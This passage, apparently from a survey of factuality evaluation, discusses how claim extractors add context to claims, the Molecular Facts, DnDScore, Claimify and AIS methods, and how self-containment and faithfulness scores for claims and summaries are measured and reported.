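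A rewriter can also do harm by adding a detail that comes from the source text. If the detail is false, or true but hard to find evidence for, the verifier may reject a claim whose core is correct. A faithfulness test won't detect this, because the source text supports every word of the rewritten claim.

In *DnDScore*, Wanner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an error-filled biography of Quentin Tarantino. One sentence reads "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." The table shows three claims from that sentence, before and after a rewriter adds context:

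| Short claim | Supported? | Rewritten claim | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was a director. | Yes | Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director. | No |
| He worked in 1930s cinema. | No | Quentin Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director. | No |
| He was highly influential in the field of directing. | Yes | Quentin Tarantino was highly influential in the field of directing in the 1930s. | No |

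The only error in the sentence is the decade. Rewriting copies the wrong decade into all three claims, so the score falls from two out of three to zero, and the verdicts no longer show which detail is wrong.

Adding the context before splitting the sentence can instead cause a claim to be counted twice. In the same example, the rewritten sentence introduces Tarantino as "an American filmmaker", and splitting it produces four claims, one of which is that he is an American filmmaker. An earlier sentence had already produced that claim, so it counts twice, and this sentence now scores three out of four. The same sentence can therefore score 67%, 0% or 75%, depending on whether and when the rewriter adds context. Huang (2026) reports that scores for medical answers also vary substantially with the splitting method, the evidence and the model.

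A test in *ElementCheck* suggests that false additions do more harm than omissions. The system lists pairs of linked names and terms from each sentence and uses them to guide verification. Adding false pairs at a rate of 10% lowered balanced accuracy from 71.3% to 61.1%, while deleting half of the pairs left it almost unchanged at 71.2%. However, the test used pairs of terms rather than rewritten claims, and the verifier had the whole sentence, which could make up for a missing pair.

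### Minimality

Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria for a good rewrite. The first, which they call decontextuality, is the requirement described earlier that a rewritten claim keep its meaning when read alone. The second, minimality, is that the rewrite add as little as possible to achieve this. They call a claim that meets both criteria a "molecular fact" because it is slightly larger than an atomic one.

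They define minimality by the amount of supporting evidence, not by the number of words. Let M be a set of rewrites that all satisfy decontextuality, and let E(m) be the set of documents that fully support a rewrite m. The best rewrite, m*, is:

m* = argmax |E(m)|, over all m in M

The formula selects the rewrite that the most documents support. In one of the paper's examples, a rewriter could describe Jason Martin as a "rugby player" or as a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys. Suppose that 20 documents support some claim about Martin, and that 15 of them make clear that he plays rugby while 4 mention the Cowboys. The formula then selects "rugby player".

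The restriction to M excludes rewrites that describe a different Jason Martin, which might have even more support but would change the meaning of the claim. It also excludes the bare name if that leaves the reader unsure which man the claim is about.

The criteria don't fit together well if taken literally. If every candidate had exactly the same truth conditions, the same documents would support them all, leaving no basis for choosing one. In practice, the candidates differ because a verifier may treat identifying details as extra statements that need evidence. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957" helps a reader identify the right person, but a strict verifier will also look for the birth date, which few documents about her mention.

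The formula is a definition that can't be applied directly, because nobody can count every document that supports a claim. Gunjal and Durrett approximate it with prompts and use human judgement to check the results.

### How often extra context could hide a correct claim

Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often rewriters add too much. They started with 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers and used GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite them with two prompts. One was the prompt that SAFE uses to add context, and the other was a simpler prompt with fewer restrictions on what to add. The experiment then had four steps:

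1. An NLI model looked for rewrites that entailed the original claim and at least one other claim from the same answer.
2. The researchers picked one of those other claims as the "banned" fact.
3. An LLM wrote an article that supported the answer's other claims but not the banned fact.
4. AlignScore checked whether the article supported the original claim, the rewrite and the banned fact.

Adding detail to a claim so that it stands alone can turn a correct claim into an apparent error if the article supports only the original. In one example, the original claim is "The album was released in 2018," and the rewrite calls it the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. An article that gives the release date without mentioning that the album is a compilation supports the original claim but not the rewrite.

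This happened with 3.9% of the claims under SAFE's prompt and 13.4% under the simple prompt. But some additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs the words "In the US", even though the evidence must then support more. Gunjal and Durrett therefore reviewed the flagged rewrites themselves and judged 43.8% of SAFE's and 72.5% of the simple prompt's to be truly non-minimal. Harmful over-additions therefore affected 1.7% of all claims for SAFE and 9.6% for the simple prompt.

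At these rates, if errors occurred independently, an answer with 15 claims would have a 23% chance of containing at least one over-addition under SAFE's prompt and a 78% chance under the simple prompt.

But the rates describe how many claims are vulnerable, not how many verdicts would be wrong. The researchers designed each article to lack the extra detail, whereas real evidence will often include it. Real source texts also contain false details, as in the Tarantino example, and then no reliable document would support the rewrite. The difference between the prompts is probably more informative than either percentage, because the researchers tested both prompts the same way.

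### Claims about people who share a name

A rewriter that changes nothing avoids over-addition, so Gunjal and Durrett also tested whether rewrites contain enough context. They used 726 claims from machine-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The verifier, again AlignScore, compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of all the people with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and any support came from the right person's page.

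They compared the bare claims with rewrites from the two earlier prompts and from their own method, which has two stages:

1. GPT-4 Turbo names the main subject of the claim and considers whether it knows of several people or things with that name. If so, it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. For "Charles Osgood" it might choose profession, and for "Julius Robert Oppenheimer" it should answer "None".
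2. The model receives the claim, the chosen type of detail and the answer that the claim came from, and rewrites the claim to identify its subject.

All three kinds of rewrite did better than the bare claims:

| Version of the claim | Average length (words) | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
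| SAFE prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but judging from the figures, about 84% of the claims were supported, so that score mostly reflects performance on supported claims. Balanced accuracy was about 50% for bare claims, 57% for SAFE, 59% for the simple prompt and 60% for the molecular method. The molecular method's lead in catching unsupported claims comes from only about six claims, so the ranking of the top two is uncertain. Even the best method missed more than 60% of the unsupported claims.

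Their breakdown of the errors shows the trade-off more clearly. With bare claims, 16.2% of all cases were errors where a true claim matched pages about more than one person. Molecular rewriting reduced this to 9.2%. But cases where a true claim matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%, as would happen if the right person's page lacked some of the added details. The simple prompt had a similar effect, with the two rates at 7.9% and 3.9%.

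Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a rewrite is minimal, so Gunjal and Durrett also had people judge rewrites of 25 randomly chosen claims:

| Rewriter | Minimal | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE prompt | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Simple prompt | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Molecular | 13 | 6 | 6 |

SAFE's prompt never added too much, but it usually left the subject ambiguous. It produced 19 ambiguous claims, compared with 6 for the molecular method, a gap large enough to take seriously even in a small sample. A prompt that adds little also makes fewer unnecessary additions, which helps explain SAFE's low rate of over-addition in the earlier experiment.

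The other comparisons are weaker. The molecular method and the simple prompt differ by one claim on ambiguity. With 25 claims, the molecular method's rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to 70%. The numbers support Gunjal and Durrett's conclusion that their method balances the two criteria, but nearly half of its rewrites still had one fault or the other. The sample also came from biographies chosen for their ambiguous names, so these rates shouldn't be expected in ordinary text.

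### The model's memory as a source

Metropolitansky and Larson object that Molecular Facts relies on what the model learned in training rather than on the sentence and its context, which risks introducing errors. They also object that the method requires the model to resolve every ambiguity, even when the text doesn't contain the answer.

A text about Ann Jansson is unlikely to mention that other people have the same name, so a rewriter needs outside knowledge to notice the ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson say that Claimify would class a shared name as an ambiguity, but Claimify's instructions forbid outside knowledge, so it has no obvious way to discover that a name is shared.

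The model's memory is a much riskier source for the missing detail than the text. If the text never gives Jansson's profession, the model may supply the profession of the best-known person with that name, and the claim could then be about the wrong woman. The second stage of Gunjal and Durrett's method includes the original answer, so the model can take the detail from the text, but they don't describe anything that limits the model to that text.

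A rewriter could use outside knowledge or a search to check whether a name is shared, then take the identifying detail only from the source text. If the source had no such detail, the rewriter would have to leave the claim ambiguous or not extract it.

The method is also limited because it assumes that only one person or thing in each claim is ambiguous. That assumption was reasonable for these biographies, but the method wouldn't help with the word "architect" in the Miller claim.

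### Verifying the short claim alongside its rewrite

Wanner and colleagues keep the added context but don't ask the verifier to check it. Their method, DnDScore, works as follows:

1. An extractor such as DnD produces a list of short claims and a matching list of rewritten ones.
2. The verifier receives a reference document, one short claim and its rewritten version.
3. The verifier decides whether the document supports the short claim, using the rewritten version only to understand it.
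4. The score is the share of short claims that the document supports.

In the Tarantino example, the verifier would check "He was a director" and use the rewrite, "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", to work out who "he" is. The short claim would pass despite the false decade in the rewrite. The error would still count against the biography, but only once, through "He worked in 1930s cinema."

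This works well when the verifier can separate context that fixes a claim's meaning from context that adds another statement. The form of the rewrite doesn't show which is which. In the Tarantino rewrite, the name fixes the meaning and "1930s" adds a statement. In "Stephen Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's immigration policies", the phrase "of Trump's immigration policies" determines what "architect" means, and a verifier that ignored it would again look for someone who designs buildings.

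DnDScore also offers little protection if the rewriter identifies the wrong person, because the verifier would then misinterpret "he" and check the short claim against facts about someone else. In their tests on biographies, Wanner and colleagues used the subject's own Wikipedia page as the reference, which made such mistakes less likely and made web search unnecessary. A system that does search the web would still have to decide how much of the rewrite to put in the query.

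DnDScore changed the verdicts on some claims compared with checking each claim in isolation. These changes show an improvement only if the new verdicts match human labels more often than the old ones.

A comparison in *ElementCheck* comes closer to such a test, because it measures accuracy on labelled sentences. ElementCheck keeps each sentence whole, fills in its references and examines the parts separately only if the sentence is complex. DnDScore and ElementCheck, both using GPT-4o-mini, had nearly identical balanced accuracy in telling supported sentences from unsupported ones (68.7% and 68.8%). DnDScore did better when the verifier also had to distinguish false statements from those with too little evidence (54.1% against 51.1%). Keeping the sentence whole therefore loses little accuracy and avoids rewriting split claims, but it gives less detail about which part is wrong.

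Surprisingly, in the DnDScore experiments, the original sentence supported the extracted claims about as often after rewriting as before. The support rate was 95.7% for claims that had only been split and 95.9% after the molecular method had rewritten them. Wanner and colleagues suggest that the source supported the additions, or that the additions were too small to affect the judgement.

One of their own examples favours the second explanation. In the original sentence, "he" gained recognition in the mid-1990s for a role in *Schindler's List*. The rewrite describes him as "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland", but the original sentence alone supports neither the name nor the place. A judge that accepts most rewrites of this kind is not sensitive enough to detect unfaithful additions.

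### Marking inferred content with brackets

Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets. Suppose a user asks for an overview of celebrities' stances on the Middle East, and one sentence of the answer is "John has called for peace." Claimify may return:

> John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East].

The prompt first asks the model for a list of claims that can stand alone. It then explains that each fact-checker will have only one claim, without the question, and asks for a final version with any essential clarifications in brackets. Metropolitansky and Larson recommend marking these clarifications because inferred details are less reliable than those stated in the sentence.

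Brackets make it easier to see why a check failed. If John called for peace in Ukraine and never mentioned the Middle East, a reviewer can see that the error may have come from the extractor's inference rather than the answer. A system could also check the unbracketed words and treat the bracketed ones as context, similar to how DnDScore uses its rewrites.

Bracketing an inference doesn't change how a verifier treats it, though. The verifier in the Cmax tests was told to reject any statement with an unsupported part, with no exception for brackets, so a false detail inside them could still get a correct claim rejected. Telling the verifier to ignore all brackets would also be a mistake, because some bracketed details, such as "in the Middle East", limit what the claim means. Others, such as "a celebrity", could probably be dropped without affecting the verdict.

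### Refusing to extract

Sometimes the surrounding text doesn't settle what a sentence means, and any rewrite would be a guess. Claimify's disambiguation stage handles these cases as follows:

1. The model expands partial names and abbreviations if the question or the preceding sentences give the full form. Otherwise, it leaves them as they are.
2. It looks for words with an unclear reference, including times such as "next year".
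3. It looks for grammar that allows more than one reading.
4. For each ambiguity, it considers whether a group of readers with the same context would probably agree on the meaning.
5. If they would agree in every case, it rewrites the sentence. If they would disagree about even one, it answers "Cannot be decontextualized", and Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence.

The model does this three times, and the sentence goes on to the next step only if at least two attempts succeed. One sentence in the prompt's examples is "At the time, he led the company's operations and finance teams." The question is about a company called TurboCorp, and the previous sentence says that John Smith moved into management in 2010. Readers would probably agree that "at the time" means 2010, "he" means John Smith, and "the company" means TurboCorp, so the model can fill in all three.

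Ambiguous grammar is harder to spot because every word may be clear. One example sentence credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies made both kinds of advances, or that each made only one kind. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, readers would probably choose the second meaning. If the context describes both companies only as "environmental pioneers", the model should refuse to choose.

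The stage also looks for sentences that leave it unclear whether a view is the writer's or that of the person described. For example, a sentence may say that John emphasized the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have made the point about mentorship, or the writer may have added it. A rewriter that chose the wrong reading could attribute an opinion to someone who never expressed it.

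Magomere and colleagues build refusal into a smaller extractor that needs only one model call per sentence. The model works through four steps:

1. Keep the part of the sentence that someone could check, if there is one.
2. Rewrite that part to stand alone, using only the user's question and up to two sentences on either side, or answer "Cannot be decontextualized".
3. Identify relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, negation or who said something.
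4. Split the rewritten sentence into claims.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned these steps from about 13,700 examples written by a 405-billion-parameter one. It then trained by reinforcement learning, using the rewards described earlier and another for correct formatting. The LLM judge also checked for "ungrounded additions", so the model could lose reward for inventing context as well as for leaving it out.

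Removing the checklist lowered macro F1 from 73.2 to 71.7 on one dataset and from 67.2 to 66.1 on another. The checklist covers several other qualities, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of avoiding invented context. The formatting reward may discourage refusal, because part of it depends on producing a non-empty list of claims. If a refusal leaves the list empty, the model would lose some reward and could learn to guess instead. The main results don't include a refusal rate, so it is unclear how often the trained model refuses.

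### What refusal costs in coverage

Refusing an ambiguous sentence protects faithfulness but reduces coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson state that Claimify drops the whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity, even if other parts are clear and checkable. One dropped sentence cites CNN on the benefits of solar power and includes a forecast that solar power could dominate the US electricity grid "as early as 10 years ...". The answer doesn't give the current year, and it is unclear whether the forecast is CNN's or the writer's. Dropping the sentence also discards its clear statement that solar power doesn't emit greenhouse gases.

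The researchers left refused sentences out of the coverage calculation, so the scores don't reflect what is lost when Claimify refuses a sentence. Claimify extracted at least one claim from 93.9% of the remaining sentences that contained a factual claim. The researchers excluded 590 of the 6,490 BingCheck sentences, either because Claimify had refused them or because they were invalid, as questions and introductions to lists were. Invalid sentences made up 8% of the total, or about 520, which leaves about 70 valid sentences that Claimify refused, or roughly 1% of the total.

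If all 70 contained a factual claim, including them would lower the 93.9% to about 92%. That drop seems acceptable for avoiding guesses, at least on these answers. It may be larger for text with longer lists or more references to distant passages. Five of Metropolitansky and Larson's six examples of refused sentences are list items, and the disambiguation stage receives only the five sentences before each one.

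A system could discard less by keeping whatever is true under every plausible reading. One refused list item mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or created the project, but the announcement was on that date under either reading. An extractor could keep the date and leave out Taniguchi's role if the context identified the competition.

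Refusals can also distort the factuality score. Errors in the dropped sentences don't count, so vague writing can score better than clear writing with the same mistakes. Reporting the number of refused sentences next to the score would make this visible.

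## Asking both questions in order and combining the answers

Even a cautious extractor lets some unclear claims through, so a grader has to ask both whether each claim is clear on its own and whether the source supports it. Asking about clarity first, with the source out of sight, helps with two problems. A grader can't decide whether a source supports "The sponsor apologised" without knowing which sponsor the claim means. And a grader who has just read the Ruiz text will take "She left after three weeks" to be about Ana Ruiz, without noticing that the claim never names her.

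### Attributable to Identified Sources

Rashkin and colleagues built this order into a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). They designed it for whole outputs of language models, such as conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables. In their main example, the conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, a user asks how old he was when it came out and the system replies, "he was 25 years old".

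To check that reply against a source, a reader must first work out its explicature, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Suppose the system cites a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. The definition allows the reader to subtract one date from the other, so the reader would agree that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

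In full, a sentence s in a context c is AIS if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies, along with s, one or more passages P from some collection of documents.
2. The meaning of s in c is clear.
3. The explicature of s is a declarative sentence that a reader can understand knowing only when someone said it.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", where s now stands for the explicature.

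The third condition excludes questions but allows "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", because the reader is assumed to know the date. The fourth tests faithfulness, not truth, and the guidelines tell annotators to ignore whether the source is trustworthy. It is also strict, so a document that says the New York subway opened in 1904 does not support the answer that it opened in late 1904.

In the earlier notation, the source text T served both to interpret a claim and to support it. AIS separates these roles. Annotators may use the context c to interpret the output, but under the guidelines they must ignore the source P until they have decided what the output means.

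### Hiding the source

Five annotators judged each output in two stages. They first saw the output without its source and said whether they could understand all the information in it. Those who answered yes then saw the source and said whether it fully supported the output, answering no if even one detail was unsupported.

Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source in the first stage. People are used to cooperating in conversation, so they tend to forgive vague wording, especially when they can use a source to fill in what's missing.

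*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers weak support for this. Its LLM judges decided whether a response addressed the user's request before checking it against a document. Showing them the document at the first step lowered macro F1 against human labels for all three judges, in one case from 56.3 to 47.6. But accuracy hardly changed, and the judges were assessing relevance, not clarity.

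The first stage of AIS tests self-containment only when annotators receive no context. In conversations, they see the earlier turns. If a user asks who plays Doug in *Days of Our Lives*, annotators should accept "he is played by Bill Hayes" as clear, although it could not stand alone. For summaries and table descriptions, annotators receive no context, so a summary that begins "seismologists put the magnitude at 7.9" fails because it never identifies the earthquake.

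Even then, it can't show whether the meaning has changed, so the Miller claim would pass. The second stage would catch the problem only if annotators still read the claim as being about buildings after seeing the source. Metropolitansky and Larson give their LLM the context because their definition requires a claim to mean the same thing on its own as it does in context. A grader could get the benefits of both designs by paraphrasing the claim before seeing the source, then comparing the paraphrase with the source.

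### What the two stages found

Rashkin and colleagues tested AIS on 200 outputs from each of several systems. The conversational systems in the table below are versions of T5, a small model by today's standards. Some had only general pretraining, and others also had training on the task. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Answers in conversations | Interpretable | Attributable, if interpretable | Both |
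|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, small | 43.0% | 82.6% | 35.5% |
| Pretrained only, base | 47.0% | 69.1% | 32.5% |
| Task-trained, no document, small | 57.8% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Task-trained, no document, base | 59.8% | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| Task-trained, with document, small | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87.0% |
| Task-trained, with document, base | 98.0% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Human reference answers | 99.0% | 87.8% | 86.9% |

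The small pretrained model often produced fragments, such as "ginger" when asked how the members of the Wildhearts met. Annotators could interpret fewer than half of its outputs, yet its attribution score of 82.6% was not significantly below the best score in the column. The small task-trained model with the document passed both stages more than twice as often, but comparing attribution scores alone would make the two models look almost equally good.

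For news summaries, the differences were almost entirely in the second stage:

| Summaries | Interpretable | Attributable, if interpretable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchSum, which copies sentences | 90.0% | 99.4% | 89.5% |
| Pointer-Generator, which mixes copying and writing | 90.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
| BigBird, which writes new text | 90.0% | 87.2% | 78.5% |
| Human reference summaries | 86.0% | 54.1% | 46.5% |

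The reference summaries came from highlights that journalists wrote to accompany the articles. One summary stated that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their division, which the article never mentions. The writer may have assumed that sports readers already knew this.

The interpretability figures for summaries are probably too high. Two of the researchers graded 50 summaries and compared their consensus with the annotators' answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for attribution but -0.04 for interpretability, which is no better than chance. The researchers were generally stricter than the annotators, who had accepted one summary that began "in fact, it's an advert from cosmetics giant revlon" without explaining what "it" was. Hiding the source evidently doesn't stop people from being lenient. For conversations, where annotators could use the earlier turns, alpha for interpretability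 was 0.54.

Later work often kept the name AIS but reduced it to one label. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), raters answered both questions, but an answer counted as attributable only if at least two raters said the passage supported it. All other answers, whether unclear or unsupported, got a zero. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) describes AutoAIS, an automatic version in which an NLI model judges whether the passage entails the question and answer together, with no separate interpretability stage.

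### Four scales for scientific claims

Wright and colleagues applied a similar order to claims extracted from biomedical papers. Their three expert annotators used four scales:

| Scale | Grades | Meaning of the top grade | Needed to be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1 to 3 | Free of grammatical errors and understandable | 2 or 3 |
| Decontextualization | 0 or 1 | Interpretable alone, with a meaning the context does not alter | 1 |
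| Atomicity | 0 or 1 | About a single entity or process | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 1 to 5 | Correct, fully supported and complete | 4 or 5 |

Wright and colleagues had annotators grade decontextualization only if the claim was legible, and atomicity and faithfulness only if it was also decontextualized. They reasoned that annotators can't judge a claim's accuracy without knowing what it means. Unlike the AIS annotators, theirs needed to know the original context to grade decontextualization, because they considered whether that context would change the claim's meaning.

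They compared two extractors on the same 100 sentences. ClaimGen-Entity is their biomedical version of QACG, and ClaimGen-BART is the extractor trained on claims written by experts.

| Extractor | Claims | Decontextualized | Atomic | Average faithfulness | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimGen-Entity | 893 | 55.6% | 85.3% | 3.54 | 111 (12.4%) |
| ClaimGen-BART | 156 | 84.4% | 80.7% | 4.15 | 69 (44.2%) |

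The averages make ClaimGen-Entity look much better than its 12.4% acceptance rate. Its fluency average of 2.51 means that at most a quarter of its claims were illegible, so between about 375 and 500 claims were graded for faithfulness. Only 111 were acceptable, and at most 15% of those graded could have been rejected for atomicity. So more than half must have scored 3 or lower for faithfulness. A 3 means the claim contains nothing incorrect but the source doesn't explicitly state it.

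ClaimGen-Entity still produced more acceptable claims in total, 111 against 69. Someone who planned to review every claim by hand might prefer it, though they would have to reject 782 claims instead of 87. Wright and colleagues did not study whether the extra claims covered more of the source text.

Their faithfulness scale also mixes support with completeness. A claim gets 5 if it is correct and complete, and 4 if it is correct but leaves something out. Taken literally, this conflicts with atomicity, because an atomic claim drawn from a complex sentence has to omit most of that sentence. The annotators seem to have applied the scale flexibly, since they gave a 5 to the claim that Sardinia has a remarkable richness of endemic species, although it omits the source's statement that the island is a biodiversity hotspot.

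When grades 4 and 5 both count as accepted, completeness affects the average grade but not the acceptance rate. The cut-off also matters, and Ullrich and colleagues use a stricter one, accepting only the top grade.

*SciClaimHunt* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reused the four scales to check a large dataset of machine-written scientific claims. Four annotators graded 100 claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 for decontextualization and 0.69 for faithfulness. The paper doesn't report the grades themselves or the share of acceptable claims. Kumar and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that the claims are generally self-contained and accurate, but annotators can also agree that claims are bad. The sample included claims deliberately made false, which should get low faithfulness grades if the method worked.

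Their wording for decontextualization is also weaker. A claim passes if it is self-explanatory and needs no further information, even if its meaning differs from the original, so the Miller claim would pass.

### Three ways to report the result

Evaluators who have graded both criteria can report the share of all claims that are self-contained and, separately, the share that are faithful. They can also report a conditional score, the share of self-contained claims that are faithful, as Rashkin and colleagues do. A third option is a joint score, the share of all claims that pass both tests. Wright and colleagues calculate acceptability this way, with two further criteria added.

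These can rank systems differently. Suppose two extractors each produce 100 claims, and graders judge every claim on both criteria:

| | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained and faithful | 50 | 70 |
| Self-contained only | 5 | 15 |
| Faithful only | 40 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| **Average for self-containment** | 55% | 85% |
| **Average for faithfulness** | 90% | 75% |
| **Conditional score** | 50/55 = 91% | 70/85 = 82% |
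| **Joint score** | 50% | 70% |

A has the higher conditional score and B has the higher joint score, while each is higher on one of the separate averages. B is better for a fact-checking system that receives claims without their source, because it supplies 70 usable claims to A's 50. The conditional score excludes the 45 claims from A that nobody could interpret.

The same reversal occurs in the AIS results for table descriptions. Among interpretable outputs, 88.5% of ByT5-Base's were attributable, compared with 85.1% of T5-XL's. But annotators could interpret only 78.9% of ByT5-Base's outputs and 89.4% of T5-XL's, so the joint scores are 69.8% and 76.1%. These figures exclude outputs that annotators flagged as unusable, such as those with garbled characters. Counting T5-XL's 6% of flagged outputs as failures would lower its joint score to 71.5%, still slightly above ByT5-Base's. With 200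 outputs per model, the gaps are too small to show which model is better, but the ranking here does depend on which score is used.

### How a conditional score selects its own sample

A conditional score covers only the claims that passed the first test, and these may be easier than the rest. Vague writing about hard facts can raise the score by removing likely errors before anyone checks them, as can happen with the sentences that Claimify rejects. Two systems' conditional scores also cover different sets of claims, even if both systems worked from the same texts.

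Tests of factual knowledge have the same problem when models can decline to answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy both over all questions and over only the questions a model attempted. On questions that models had to answer from memory, GPT-5 mini declined about 68% of the time. It got 49.6% of its attempted questions right, slightly more than GPT-5.1's 48.7%, but only 16.0% of all questions, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.1. The paper uses accuracy over all questions as its main score and notes that accuracy over attempted questions rewards hedging.

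Leaving out unfaithful claims can also hide a difference between extractors. The Cmax tests covered only faithful claims, and when Google was the search engine, DnD and VeriScore nearly tied, at 78.4% and 78.3%. Multiplying those percentages by the extractors' entailment rates, 89.1% and 99.2%, gives about 70% for DnD and 78% for VeriScore. These results are approximate because the entailment rates include claims from sentences with no factual content, which the Cmax tests left out.

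A joint score avoids this by counting every failure. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a response that doesn't address the request counts as inaccurate even if the document supports it. Otherwise, a model asked why revenue fell could score well by answering only that the company "faced challenges". This rule moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first to second, although the top two models were less than one percentage point apart both before and after.

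### What averages leave out

Separate averages cover every claim, but they don't show whether the same claims fail both tests. If a share s of claims is self-contained and a share f is faithful, the joint score can be anywhere from s + f − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of s and f.

The range is narrow when both shares are high, but at lower values it can be too wide to be useful. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues report that 45% of Qwen3-4B's claims were atomic and 52% were self-contained. The share with both properties could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 45%.

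An extractor can score higher than another on both criteria and still have a lower joint score. Suppose one extractor scores 80% on each criterion because the same 20 claims in every 100 fail both tests. Its joint score is 80%. Another scores 85% on each, but no claim fails both tests, so 30 in every 100 fail one or the other and its joint score is 70%.

Sometimes a short description of the failures is enough to work out how many claims passed both tests. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims and found 99.8% faithful and 96.8% self-contained. They add that the 13 claims that needed context were all faithful, so the one unfaithful claim is a separate failure. That leaves 396 claims, or 96.6%, that passed both tests.

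Blending the criteria into one number loses more information. An extractor that scores 95% for self-containment and 65% for faithfulness has the same mean as one with the figures reversed, but the first needs to stop inventing content and the second needs to add names and dates. A combined score can also keep the flaws of the scores it combines. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes an F1 score that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. o3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 has the higher F1 score (59.7 against 57.6) because it declined to answer more often.

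Blended scores can also hide disagreement between judges. In *MatrAIx* (2026), a project that simulates people with AI agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude graded 1,000 pieces of information extracted from text on five measures that used the same scale. Their overall averages were close, at 3.77 and 3.93. But GPT-5.5 scored the validity of claims half a point lower than Claude did and coverage 0.43 points higher, and these gaps partly cancelled out in the average.

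The four counts in the first rows of the invented table avoid these problems, and anyone can calculate the other scores from them. A strict two-stage procedure can't supply all four, because graders never judge the faithfulness of claims that fail the first stage. It wouldn't separate Extractor A's 40 faithful but unclear claims, which added context could fix, from the 5 that are both unclear and unfaithful. Graders could supply the missing counts by recording whether each claim is clear before they see the source, then grading support for every claim that the source makes clear enough to judge.

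## How evaluations of summaries treat the two criteria

People often read a summary instead of the article, so it should say only what the article supports and make sense on its own. Most evaluations of summaries test only whether the article supports the summary.

Which failure is more likely depends on how the system works. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences, so it may add information that isn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues found such information in the summaries of every abstractive system they tested. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on 5 March 1898 and died soon after turning 117. One system's summary gave 5 March 1898 as the date of her death.

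An extractive summarizer copies sentences, or parts of them, from the article, so it can't make up a date. But it can copy "he" or "the decision" without the sentence that identifies the person or decision.

### Copied sentences that mislead

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often problems occur in summaries that copy text from the source. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset, and had four annotators check the 1,600 summaries for five problems. Two annotators labelled each summary independently and then resolved their differences. The last problem in the table is more subjective, so it counted only if both annotators found it.

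| Problem | What goes wrong in the summary | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something else than in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or fragment connects to the wrong text | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or fragment lacks the text it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
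| Other misleading information | The choice of sentences gives a false impression | 79 (4.9%) |

One of the articles says that most people who try to climb Everest fail, that climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans a clean-up. One summary left out the rubbish, so "that" seemed to refer to the failed climbs, which is incorrect coreference. Another summary began with "That's why", so "that" referred to nothing. This summary also joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to the fragment "to clean up the trash", as if the climbers had died while cleaning.

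In total, 484 summaries (30.3%) had at least one problem. The system with the fewest such summaries copied the first three sentences of each article, which usually belong together. The two with the most were "oracle" systems, which pick the sentences or fragments that share the most wording with a human-written summary. These passages often come from the middle of the article, where sentences depend more on what came before.

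### Unfaithful, or not self-contained?

Zhang and colleagues describe all five problems as unfaithfulness in a "broad" sense, but they say that only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce a summary that the article doesn't entail. They consider the other three less severe and accept that separating them would also be valid, but say they grouped all five for completeness.

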